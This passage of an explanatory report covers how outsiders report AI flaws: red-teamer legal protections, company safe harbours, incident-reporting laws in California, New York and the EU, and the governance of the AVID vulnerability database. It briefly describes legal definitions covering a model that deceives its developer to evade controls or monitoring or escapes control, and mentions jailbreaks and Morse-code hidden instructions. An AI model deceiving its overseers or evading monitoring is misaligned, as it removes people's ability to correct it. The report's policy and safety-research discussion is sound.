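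Officials disagreed on what to do. The Justice Department had called for specific protections for AI research. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the Copyright Office's recommendation also differed from that of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises it. The Office suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to handle the issue.

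Another round is now under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets 7 December 2026 as the deadline for the first comments on ten groups of proposed exemptions. The Office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, so the protection for security research should continue. No new exemption would begin before October 2027.

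#### Company promises

After reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety. Longpre and colleagues welcomed the change but found its scope unclear. For example, it might not cover an independent tester who studies bias, whose work may count as neither academic research nor vulnerability research.

Other company policies still focus on security. IBM (2025) defines good-faith research as testing or investigating "a security flaw or vulnerability". Anthropic's disclosure policy requires researchers to act solely to identify a reportable vulnerability and to do no more than is needed to prove it exists, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. That limit is hard to reconcile with showing that a model fails too often, which may take hundreds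 of prompts.

In January, HackerOne (2026) announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise on AI testing for companies that use its bounty platform. A company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if a third party pursues a claim over authorised work. The promise covers tests of behaviour specific to AI systems, such as unintended outputs and ways around safeguards. Conventional security research falls under a separate, older promise, and a company can adopt either or both.

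Under HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a company may not decide on its own that someone acted in bad faith, and may not withdraw protection retroactively. Both rules improve on the policies of Anthropic and Meta in early 2024, which reserved "final and sole discretion" over who was acting in good faith. But HackerOne doesn't say who decides when the company and the reporter can't agree, and only tells them to consult best practice.

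HackerOne turns on the older promise by default in new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Adopting it doesn't add products to a programme, so a company could protect people who test one chatbot and leave out another. HackerOne's explanation covers legal action but not lost accounts. CyberScoop's report on the launch names no AI developer that had signed up, and OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond to CyberScoop's request for comment.

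By late 2026, researchers have gained more protection from lawsuits than from account suspensions. Losing access is probably the more common risk, and it may matter more to many researchers.

### Could bad actors claim good faith?

A company that sees someone ask for weapon instructions 300 times can't easily tell whether the person is a researcher or a criminal. If it must leave researchers' accounts open, criminals may claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues accept that the company needs a way to tell them apart without great expense.

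The main proposed safeguard against false claims to protection is to judge people by what they do. Protection would apply only to someone who had followed the rules and could prove it later. A person who sold a jailbreak or used it to commit fraud would not be protected, and the criminal law would still apply. The duty to report promptly also discourages false claims, because a criminal who reports a jailbreak may soon be unable to use it.

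This answer works better for lawsuits than for suspensions. A court has months to examine what someone did, while a company may need to respond to a dangerous request within minutes. By the time the company learned that the claim of good faith was false, the person making the request could already have the instructions.

Universities, nonprofits or a government programme could approve researchers before their research begins and give them special access. The AI company could trace each request to the organisation that approved it, and that organisation would be responsible for misuse. Longpre and colleagues suggest testing this through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing resources with researchers. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data.

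This would let a company keep its ordinary restrictions for everyone else, but it favours people with connections to an approved organisation. A hobbyist who notices a flaw by accident won't have applied in advance. The company might also choose only friendly partners, and an organisation that has to answer for misuse may reject unusual projects.

**Review after a suspension.** The company could suspend a suspicious account at once, and the researcher could then appeal, ideally to someone outside the company. This suits newcomers better and lets the company act quickly in an emergency. But a slow appeal could still ruin a project, so the company should promise to answer by a certain date and give reasons. In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process at only three of seven companies. Having a process is not enough, since Midjourney was one of the three and still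 kept suspending Southen.

A company could require advance approval for tests of the most dangerous abilities and rely on appeals for all other tests. Someone testing for biased job advice, for example, shouldn't need a university's permission.

### Material that is illegal to possess

None of these promises can safely cover evidence of child sexual abuse material, because a company that promises not to sue still can't give anyone permission to break the criminal law. Possessing or sending such material can be a crime even for someone who only wants to report it. Some of the offences involve *strict liability*, meaning a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the person meant to do wrong.

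Testers can face legal risk before they report anything. Longpre and colleagues warn that, in some places, knowingly asking a model for certain content can be illegal, even for red-teaming. Outsiders therefore can't test whether an image generator produces such content the way they would test it for bias. The 2024 proposal asks governments to publish clear guidelines and, where appropriate, to create legal protections for responsible testing. A company's own policy could not replace these government measures.

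A person may also encounter the material by accident. If they follow the usual advice to reporters, they could commit a new offence each time they save a screenshot, repeat the prompt to confirm the result or send copies to several companies. They should instead stop testing and contact the proper authorities, without forwarding the material to a developer, a flaw database or a colleague. In the United States, the usual place to report is the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

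In their FLARE-AI survey, Longpre and colleagues found guidance on such material in only one of the 12 existing systems, the AI Incident Database. Google separately directs researchers to its process for reporting illegal content. Other forms should ask about the material at the start, as FLARE-AI does, before showing an evidence upload button, because a warning on the last page would come too late.

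## What makes a company act on a report?

Neither a reporter nor a flaw alliance can order a company to change its AI system, so the company needs another reason to act. The best evidence is for publicity. Companies have improved their products after outsiders measured the flaws and published the results, naming the companies. Laws in California, New York and the European Union require some developers to report very serious incidents to the government, but most people who report a flaw still have no right to a reply or a fix.

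### Naming the companies

The best-known study of publicity predates generative AI. In 2018 an audit called Gender Shades tested software from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese maker of Face++, that guessed whether a person in a photograph was male or female. It used photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries. The software made the most mistakes on women with darker skin, with error rates as high as 34.7 percent. The auditors published each company's results.

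In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same photographs through the three companies' software again in August 2018, and also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. All three named companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 points. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4 percent of darker-skinned women, close to the worst result in the first audit, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5 percent.

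The comparison has several weaknesses. The first round didn't include Amazon or Kairos, so their software might also have been improving. The named companies had learned exactly where their products failed, while the other two had only read about their competitors, so the study can't separate the effect of embarrassment from the effect of useful information. The second test also used the same photographs as the first, so a company could have tuned its software to those photographs without improving it as much for other people. Five companies are also too few to support a general rule.

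Even so, the audit is the most likely explanation for the improvement. Routine updates might have helped most where the error rate was highest, but it would be quite a coincidence for all three companies to make such large gains within seven months. It is less certain whether publicity works as well elsewhere. Four years later, in *Actionable Auditing Revisited*, Raji and Buolamwini (2023) wrote that researchers were still struggling to understand the real-world impact of audits.

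Gender Shades was also easier to verify than most flaw reports, because a face classifier gives one answer that is either right or wrong. Anyone with the photographs could check the result and repeat the test after a fix. A chatbot can word its answer in thousands of ways, and testers have to decide which ones count as failures.

### Seven chatbots and the voting rules

A test before the November 2026 US midterm elections shows how a company can dispute such results. Innovating for the Public Good, a US nonprofit, hired the firm Dewey Digital to put questions voters commonly ask to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The testers took the questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the wording resembled what people type. By late October they had analysed 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

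Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) found, in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, that 13.9 percent of chatbot answers about how to vote in an October sample were out of date or wrong on a stated fact. A smaller share, 5.9 percent, could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or out of date in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. In Spanish, 32 percent of the voting questions produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English.

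Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because most voters use the website or the app. Testers had known about the problem for more than two years. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a January 2024 test in which about 50 election officials, researchers and others used developer interfaces to question five AI models, and rated about half of the answers inaccurate. In the Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn't have all the answers*, the organisers acknowledged that these interfaces don't always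 give the same answers as the chatbots' websites. They tested the interfaces anyway because other companies build products on them. A voter who uses one of those products may get the answers without the safeguards, so a high error rate would still matter.

If the nonprofit's check of the website was sound, Anthropic's objection explains little of Claude's result. Testers can avoid this dispute by sending every question through both interfaces and publishing the two sets of answers side by side.

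Another test, ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), found that 29 percent of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or out of date, and that 12 percent could have seriously misled a voter. In two answers, the model Muse Spark gave the wrong date for Election Day. The two groups asked different questions and counted failures differently, so their percentages can't be compared directly. A shared set of questions, like the photographs in Gender Shades, would make it harder for a company to dismiss the results and easier to tell whether its product had improved.

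#### Did the testing change anything?

Microsoft's statement is the clearest sign of a response, but it doesn't show whether the testers caused the improvement or how large it was. Companies also prepare for elections without outside pressure. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on 20 October that ChatGPT was using voting information from Democracy Works, which compiles it with state and local election officials. The testing nonprofit published its second report six days later, so that report can't have prompted the change, although earlier criticism may have contributed.

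An older case also involves Microsoft's Copilot. The German nonprofit AlgorithmWatch studied chatbots before Germany's 2024 state elections. Its paper *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* says the research substantially improved Copilot's safeguards against election misinformation in German, though this is the group's own assessment. AlgorithmWatch also found that limited access to data greatly restricted its work on other chatbots, so companies that are harder to test may face less pressure to improve.

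### Does disclosure speed up software repairs?

Software security has larger datasets. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) estimated that publicly disclosing a vulnerability made a software maker that hadn't yet patched it nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

Suppose a company has a 1 percent chance each day of patching an undisclosed vulnerability. It would have a 50 percent chance of patching it within about 69 days. If disclosure raised the daily chance to 2.5 percent, that time would fall to about 27 days. These daily rates are invented, but they show how much an effect of this size could matter to users.

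Arora and colleagues also found that makers responded faster when CERT/CC disclosed the vulnerability. This is encouraging for coordinators, although CERT/CC may have chosen more important cases, which makers would have patched quickly anyway.

The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software engineering, plotted how long vulnerabilities from 2001 to 2003 went unpatched, and questioned the common belief that publicity makes companies hurry. A simple plot doesn't account for differences between vulnerabilities, and the public ones may have been harder to fix or belonged to slower companies. Arora and colleagues used a statistical model to allow for such differences, so their result is only as reliable as that model. It is reasonable evidence that disclosure helps, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

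The result may not carry over to all AI flaws. When a software vulnerability becomes public, attackers can use it against the maker's customers, who then demand a patch. Publishing a prompt that makes an email assistant forward private mail creates the same pressure. Publishing evidence of bias in a hiring tool doesn't enable attacks, so the pressure has to come from customers, journalists, courts or regulators. Outsiders can also easily see when a company has released a software patch, whereas an AI company can block the published examples without fixing the underlying behaviour.

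### What the law requires

A law could require a developer to tell the government about serious incidents, accept reports from outsiders, answer them, and repair the flaw. The new US state laws focus on the first of these, which companies previously did voluntarily or not at all. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of the nonprofit's assessment of AI companies, found no information about a framework at OpenAI for reporting serious incidents.

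California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the risk and insurance publisher IRMI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has enacted a similar law.

| Duty | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the government about a critical safety incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
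| Accept reports from outsiders | The state must provide a way to report | The state must provide a way to report |
| Answer the reporter | No duty | No duty |
| Repair the flaw | No general duty | No general duty |

The California deadlines come from the State Assembly's analysis of the bill. Developers there report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or to law enforcement when the threat is imminent. In New York they will report to a new office within the Department of Financial Services.

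#### Which incidents count

The definitions exclude nearly all the flaws that ARVA and similar groups work on. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers only *frontier models*, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. A critical safety incident has to fit one of four descriptions:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
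- a *catastrophic risk* becomes real, for example when a model helps someone make a weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

A lawyer who receives invented court decisions has nothing to report under this law, and neither does a job applicant rejected by a biased tool or a customer whose assistant forwards private mail. The item about deception requires no injury, but it excludes behaviour that appears in a test designed to provoke it, so a red-teamer who deliberately gets a model to deceive its developer would not have found a reportable incident.

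#### Can an outsider's report trigger a duty?

Under New York's RAISE Act, an outside report can in rare cases start the 72-hour deadline for a developer to notify the state of a critical safety incident. The deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The act doesn't require the developer to discover the facts itself. If a hospital sent a developer convincing evidence that its model had escaped control and injured a patient, the developer could not safely wait to finish its own investigation before notifying the state. A vague complaint would probably not start the deadline. Anyone reporting an incident they think qualifies should therefore explain why, include the evidence and keep proof of when the company received it.

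People can also report critical safety incidents confidentially to the state of California, through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Counsel Stack's copy of the California law lists what a report must include, such as the date, a short description and whether the incident involved a company's internal use of a model, which an outsider would often struggle to answer. New York's form has to collect the same information.

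Under the act, the New York office must review reports from developers, but it "may" review reports from the public. An outsider could therefore file a report correctly and nobody might read it. This discretion protects a small office from having to review more complaints than it can handle, but requiring it to acknowledge and briefly sort each report would have taken much less work than a full investigation.

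When a New York developer releases a frontier model or a substantially modified version of one, it must also publish a way for people to contact it. An email address would presumably be enough, and the act doesn't require anyone to read the messages.

#### Secrecy and penalties

Outsiders may never learn what happened to an incident report. According to CalMatters (2025), the public can't obtain California's reports through records requests. The state shares them with the legislature and the governor, but may first remove information that companies call trade secrets. California's first summary of the reports is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's reports are also exempt from public records requests, and its first summary is due a year after California's, with companies' names removed. Neither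 arrangement can create much of the public pressure that followed Gender Shades.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences the California reports will have. In New York, the attorney general can sue a developer with annual revenue above $500 million for failing to report an incident, but individuals can't sue under the act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These sums are small for the largest AI companies, although a public lawsuit might worry them more.

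New York has started preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November, and the new office has opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The New York act doesn't generally require companies to repair flaws, but a company can take on that duty through the framework it publishes. Each large developer must publish one describing how it handles catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer doesn't follow it. A reporter who finds a dangerous ability therefore has reason to check whether the framework promises a response. As with model cards, however, a company can reduce its obligations by promising less.

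#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Its definition of a serious incident is broader than New York's. One death or serious harm to one person's health can qualify, as can a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice for these developers sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

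The Act also has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which include many hiring tools. Longpre and colleagues cite one of them, Article 73, as an example of governments beginning to make incident reporting mandatory. Once these rules apply to a hiring tool, its maker might have to report illegal discrimination that no US state would treat as a critical safety incident. The person who discovered the discrimination would still have no right to an answer from the company.

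The EU's penalties are also much larger. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

### Records that a regulator can demand

A regulator can sometimes use older powers to obtain records that a company would not give to someone reporting a flaw. In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the FTC had asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony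 from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

The FTC doesn't need a special AI law to investigate AI companies for unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company advertises an assistant as safe for private mail despite having 20 reports that strangers can steal the mail, those reports could help show that the advertising was deceptive, even long after the company ignored them. They would also make it hard for the company to argue that it hadn't known.

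But a reporter can't make the FTC open an investigation, and documents from one may remain confidential. The FTC's questions are also not proof that either company broke the law. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. Investigations can therefore pressure a company before they reach any conclusion, but they could also make its employees more reluctant to write down what they know about a flaw.

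### What ARVA advised in 2023

ARVA considered the problem of unresponsive companies before any of these laws existed. In June 2023, it answered two of the 34 questions in a US government consultation on AI accountability. Anderson summarises ARVA's advice in *ARVA Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment*.

ARVA recommended telling a company before the public when there was evidence that the company would take the report seriously and reduce the problem. Otherwise, a reporter might publish without warning the company, but only after an adjudicating body had weighed the ethics. That body would also explain the flaw to the communities it affected, help developers prevent further harm, and bring people together to discuss how the system was used and what recourse they had.

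This would reward companies that respond to reports by giving them time to prepare a repair before publication. A fixed 90-day wait gives the same time to a company that ignores every report. But a reporter would need to know how the company has behaved in the past. AVID doesn't record this, and hired testers often hear nothing back about their own findings. ARVA could make its advice more practical by publishing how long each company takes to reply and how many reported flaws it repairs.

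The adjudicating body doesn't exist either, nor does the independent appeal panel that Cattell and colleagues later proposed. ARVA's rule could cause harm if reporters had to wait for someone to create one of these bodies. Someone who finds bias in a hiring tool shouldn't need a committee's approval to warn applicants.

ARVA also asked for standard reporting formats and a central database with severity scores and known remedies. FLARE-AI now provides a possible format, and the bill before Congress would create a database. Both would make it easier to show that a company knew about a flaw, but they wouldn't force the company to fix it.

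### When a company doesn't reply

If a company doesn't reply, the report may only have gone to the wrong place. Longpre and colleagues note that some developers have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. A reporter should check the published scope and send the report once more, with the evidence and a date by which they expect an answer. They should also save copies of everything they send, because the company or a regulator may later need to establish who knew what.

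After that, the best step depends on the flaw. If the maker of the email assistant ignores two messages, the reporter can report the vulnerability to CERT/CC and keep the working prompt private in the meantime. If the company ignores CERT/CC too, a public notice would let customers cut off the assistant's access to their mail.

CERT/CC would be less useful for reporting a hiring tool that gives women lower scores, because no attacker is involved. The reporter could write to employers that use the tool, since they can stop using it the same day and the maker may pay more attention to a customer than to a stranger. An agency that enforces discrimination law may also be interested, particularly if a rejected applicant is willing to complain. If the maker advertises the tool as unbiased, the reporter can send the evidence to the FTC or a state attorney general, although neither has to take up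 the case.

The state channels for critical safety incidents are useful only for the extreme cases they cover. California's portal is open now, but New York's new office does not start work until January 2027. Before then, someone in New York who learns of an immediate danger to life should call the emergency services.

People who report a flaw can also publish it, though depending on the timing, this may put users or themselves at risk. A database entry leaves a record that others can find, but few customers will see it, so telling a journalist or a professional association may be more effective. For example, the court decisions that ChatGPT invented mattered to bar associations and judges as much as to OpenAI.

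A report will be harder to ignore if the reporter follows the example of Gender Shades by asking several companies' products the same questions, publishing the results with the companies' names, and sharing the questions. Each company should get a chance to point out mistakes, such as a test of the wrong interface. The reporter should also keep some questions private for a second test a few months later.

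## To whom are the alliances themselves accountable?

Groups such as ARVA decide which AI failures to record, what to call them, whom to name and how much evidence to require. Their mistakes can damage a developer's reputation or leave out the people a flaw has hurt. As a US charity, ARVA answers to tax and state authorities for how it uses its money, but those authorities don't check database entries. ARVA has published its data, its software and its leaders' names. It doesn't appear to have published its accounts, its bylaws or a conflict-of-interest policy, and no outside body seems to hear complaints about its editing.

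### What ARVA discloses

| Subject | Public | Apparently not public |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Six leaders, and the names of two board members in 2023 | A current list of directors, how ARVA chooses them and how long they serve |
| Money | Two grant-makers, and donations through the website Open Collective | Annual accounts |
| Conflicts of interest | Some leaders' employers | A policy on when leaders must step aside |
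| Editing | The format of records, and the fact that the AVID team reviews submissions | Detailed rules for accepting, rejecting or correcting an entry |

AVID's *Community* page lists the leaders as Carol Anderson, Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Nathan Butters, Jekaterina Novikova, Brian Pendleton and Subho Majumdar. In its review of 2023, AVID also thanked two ARVA board members, Kush Varshney and Rumman Chowdhury, the founder of Humane Intelligence. A charity's board can normally replace its managers, but without a current list of members, an outsider can't tell whether Varshney or Chowdhury still serves, or whether the board includes anyone independent of the people who run the database.

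Many small charities publish as little as ARVA does. People usually look for a US charity's accounts in its federal tax return, but a charity that normally takes in $50,000 or less a year can file a short electronic notice that contains no accounts. The gaps are therefore not a sign of wrongdoing, but they are awkward for an organisation that wants AI companies to be open about their failures. ARVA could fill most of the gaps with a list of directors, a page of figures and a short policy.

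### Grants and day jobs

ARVA has relied on volunteers, grants and donations. In May 2023 it won a grant from the Brown Institute for Media Innovation, which Columbia and Stanford universities share. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, paid for ARVA's research with Data & Society on red-teaming. ARVA said it would spend donations on events, membership fees and support for particular projects. It promised to publish every contribution but to withhold the donor's name if the donor preferred.

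Neither grant came from a company whose models AVID records, so no developer could threaten to withdraw the money over an unwelcome entry. But a grant for workshops or research doesn't necessarily pay anyone to check submissions, which is less attractive work and never ends.

The leaders' other jobs raise different questions. At the end of 2023, Majumdar was co-founder and head of AI at Vijil, a start-up that helps developers build and run trustworthy AI agents. Butters was a senior product manager at Salesforce, working on protections for its AI products. Blili-Hamelin was a senior consultant at BABL AI, where, according to Data & Society, he audited algorithms. Some of these jobs may have changed since.

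ARVA probably could not afford to hire such people. They know how product teams work and what evidence engineers can use. Butters wrote that he wanted to use his "proximity to power" to support people in the Global South, and someone inside a large software company may well be able to do that.

The same jobs could affect what the database contains, even if everyone acts in good faith. If someone reported a flaw in a Salesforce assistant, Butters would know the product better than his colleagues but would also have a reason to doubt the report. Majumdar would have a reason to believe a report about a product that competes with Vijil's. Auditors and makers of safety tools also tend to get more business when the public worries about AI, which might lead them to see more failures as serious.

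The 2026 rebuild moved AVID towards general-purpose AI and agents, the area Vijil works in. Majumdar gave reasonable technical grounds for the change, the rest of the industry was moving the same way, and there is no evidence that commercial interests played any part. But ARVA hasn't said who took part in the decision or whether anyone objected to dropping narrow systems.

ARVA could prevent most conflicts of interest by requiring its leaders to list their employers and clients, and to leave entries about those companies and their direct competitors to someone else. With six leaders, it should usually have someone without a conflict who can take over.

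### Can a developer answer an entry?

In 2024, Cattell and colleagues wrote that AVID and the AI Incident Database had no way for developers to rebut entries. They worried about unfairness in both directions. A report that accuses a model of bias may itself rest on a biased sample, which outsiders sometimes can't detect, and if a database accepts it, people lose trust in a system that works. But a developer can also reject a sound report by citing statistics that nobody else can check, and if the database then rejects the report too, the flaw remains.

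The criticism is now less true of the AI Incident Database. Its editors follow detailed public rules, which Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, updated in October. The database records allegations of harm and doesn't rule on whether each one is true, so editors have to choose their words accordingly:

- If a claim comes from a lawsuit or a news report, they write "allegedly" or "reportedly".
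- If a company admits an event but not wrongdoing, they state the event as fact and stay cautious about the rest.
- If a court or regulator finds a violation, they state the finding directly.
- If a company settles without admitting anything, the wrongdoing remains an allegation.

Editors aren't allowed to guess who made a system. If a law firm files invented citations without revealing which chatbot it used, editors can't name OpenAI merely because ChatGPT is popular. They also leave out private victims' names when the names add nothing. Editors can depart from the rules to represent the evidence more fairly, but they should briefly record any departure that affects things like the date, who is blamed or whether a victim is named.

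They can also attach a response to an incident after publication. The guide defines a response as a concrete action, such as an investigation, a correction or compensation, so a bare denial wouldn't qualify. A company could presumably publish its denial and submit it as another source about the event. The editors would still decide how to use it, and the guide warns them that an institution's account of itself may be self-protective.

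The 2024 criticism still appears to hold for AVID. The AVID team reviews reports, and anyone can propose a change to the database on GitHub, where the history of changes is public. A developer could dispute an entry that way, but someone reading the entry would have no reason to look for the dispute on GitHub. ARVA also doesn't seem to have told developers that they may reply, set itself a deadline for answering them, or given entries a place for replies.

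Some developers would have good reason to complain about AVID's records of failures. These include a test that Kimi-K2 apparently passed every time. The entry on BERT names Hugging Face but not Google, so a reader could easily blame the wrong company.

AVID's tool for drafting reports from a web address could add more errors of this kind. GCVE (2026), a separate initiative for numbering vulnerabilities, has published a standard for labelling records that AI helped write or analyse, so readers can judge how far to trust them. Majumdar announced no such label for AVID's tool. Editors at the AI Incident Database must treat automatically fetched details as a draft and check them against the source.

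Makers should be able to reply to a report but not to veto it. If the maker of a hiring tool says that private data disproves a report of bias, ARVA could print the statement beside the report, mark the entry as disputed, and change the finding only if the maker produced evidence. This would take far fewer resources than the independent appeal panel that Cattell and colleagues proposed, but ARVA would still be judging complaints about its own work. It would also struggle to find an outside judge from related projects, because the same people work on several of them. For example, Pendleton helps lead both ARVA and AI Village, and McGregor helped write the AI Incident Database's guide, the FLARE-AI paper and the main account of the 2024 DEF CON trial.

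### Who speaks for the community?

ARVA uses "community" both for the people who do its work, whom AVID describes as volunteer engineers, hackers and researchers, and for the people AI systems affect, such as job applicants or patients. When Blili-Hamelin and colleagues wrote that communities should have the power to identify and reduce harmful flaws, they meant the affected people. The statement's seven signatories were ARVA's leaders and colleagues, and ARVA has published nothing to suggest that affected people chose them.

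ARVA once planned to give outsiders a larger role. The Brown Institute's *AVID* page describes a project for 2023 and 2024 with four parts, which ARVA completed to different degrees as far as public records show:

| Promise | What followed |
|---|---|
| Participatory workshops and user studies | ARVA held several workshops in 2023, some of them before the grant; no user studies seem to be public |
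| A community-led scheme for classifying failures | A working group started in July 2023; since 2026, any organisation can add its own scheme |
| A community-led editorial process | Volunteers began building an editing tool in December 2023, but the AVID team reviews reports |
| A governance structure that lets people participate | No sign that ARVA built one |

The library of classification schemes helps outsiders, because a patients' group could sort the records by its own idea of harm without ARVA's agreement. But the group still couldn't decide which records AVID accepts. The 2026 change of scope excluded many of the systems that affect people who have never used a chatbot, so it would have been a good test of community governance, but Majumdar's announcement mentions no vote or consultation.

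ARVA may have had good reasons to stop short of elected seats. They take time to organise, a small group of enthusiasts can capture them, and a tenant or a nurse may not want to spend evenings discussing file formats. ARVA might do better to take a smaller step: publish proposed changes a month in advance, ask a few affected groups for comments, pay them for their time and explain which suggestions it rejected. That would give people some influence over the decisions that matter to them without asking them to help run the database.

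### Could the records help attackers?

An AVID entry that helps an engineer repeat a test can also help a criminal. For most of the database the extra danger is small, because the CVE entries were already public and anyone can run the free scanner behind the automated tests. The comparisons between models may help attackers a little more, since someone who wanted to hide instructions in Morse code could look up which of six models handled the trick worst.

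Jailbreak entries are riskier if they include a prompt that still works. Reports that ARVA has received but not yet published are also riskier. AVID didn't accept anonymous reports when Longpre and colleagues examined its form, so a thief who broke into its files might find unfixed flaws along with the names of the people who reported them. FLARE-AI avoids this risk by not keeping reports, but AVID can't do the same because it is a database.

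ARVA doesn't appear to have said who can read unpublished submissions, how it protects them or when it deletes them. It could store prompts that trigger a flaw separately from the flaw's public description, limit access to two or three people and release the prompts only after the developer has had time to respond. This would make some entries less useful to researchers, who would have to ask for the details.

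Until ARVA explains its practice, a reporter with a dangerous exploit should send it to the developer or CERT/CC first and to AVID later. They should also avoid submitting it through GitHub, because anyone can see a proposal to a public GitHub project as soon as it is submitted.

### The day CVE nearly lost its only funder

A shared database can also fail if its funding stops. This nearly happened in 2025 to the CVE list, which security teams around the world rely on. MITRE runs the list with funding from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. On 15 April, MITRE confirmed that the funding would lapse the next day. CISA extended the contract late that night, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025).

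The contract was worth $57.8 million, and the extension ran for 11 months. The Record (2025) asked CISA what would happen after that and got no answer. Some members of the programme's board had meanwhile set up a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, as an alternative. Kent Landfield, one of the foundation's officers, called CVE "too important to be vulnerable itself" (quoted in Security Boulevard, *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program*, 2025).

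Others prepared for a collapse too. The European Union launched its own vulnerability database, and private companies reserved blocks of CVE numbers, according to a summary on the news site daily.dev. The companies' precaution made sense because many organisations have copies of the old records, but none of those copies gives them the authority to number new ones. If several groups had numbered bugs separately, the same bug might have received several numbers.

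#### What changed afterwards

The immediate danger has passed. CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract, and the programme appears to have moved to a protected line in CISA's budget, according to unnamed sources in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (Brumfield, 2026). The board learned in January 2026 that the programme had funding well beyond March, but even board members couldn't see the terms of the contract. Board member Tod Beardsley, who used to work at CISA, still described the funding as year to year in a summer article for the security company runZero (2026). The two accounts could both be right, since a protected budget line may still need new money each year, but outsiders can't check while the contract is secret.

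Some members of Congress want to write the programme into law. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, reported in June on a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill. Beardsley describes what the amendment would do:

- CISA would control the programme, which it now only sponsors.
- The board would shrink from 24 seats, including three for liaisons, to at most 15.
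- CISA's director would appoint the rotating members, but could remove a member only for specific causes such as neglect of duty.
- Money for the programme would stay available until spent, instead of expiring at the end of the year.
- CISA could accept voluntary contributions from other countries.

Beardsley likes much of this. The present board can advise MITRE but has trouble getting it to improve its website or the quality of its records. He also worries that other countries might leave a programme that the US government openly controlled, and that the board might become political. By August, CISA favoured putting the programme into law but warned against rules so rigid that the programme could not adapt, according to DiMolfetta's *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to Ripon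 Advance's *Several Calvert-led priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). It is unclear whether the bill included the CVE amendment.

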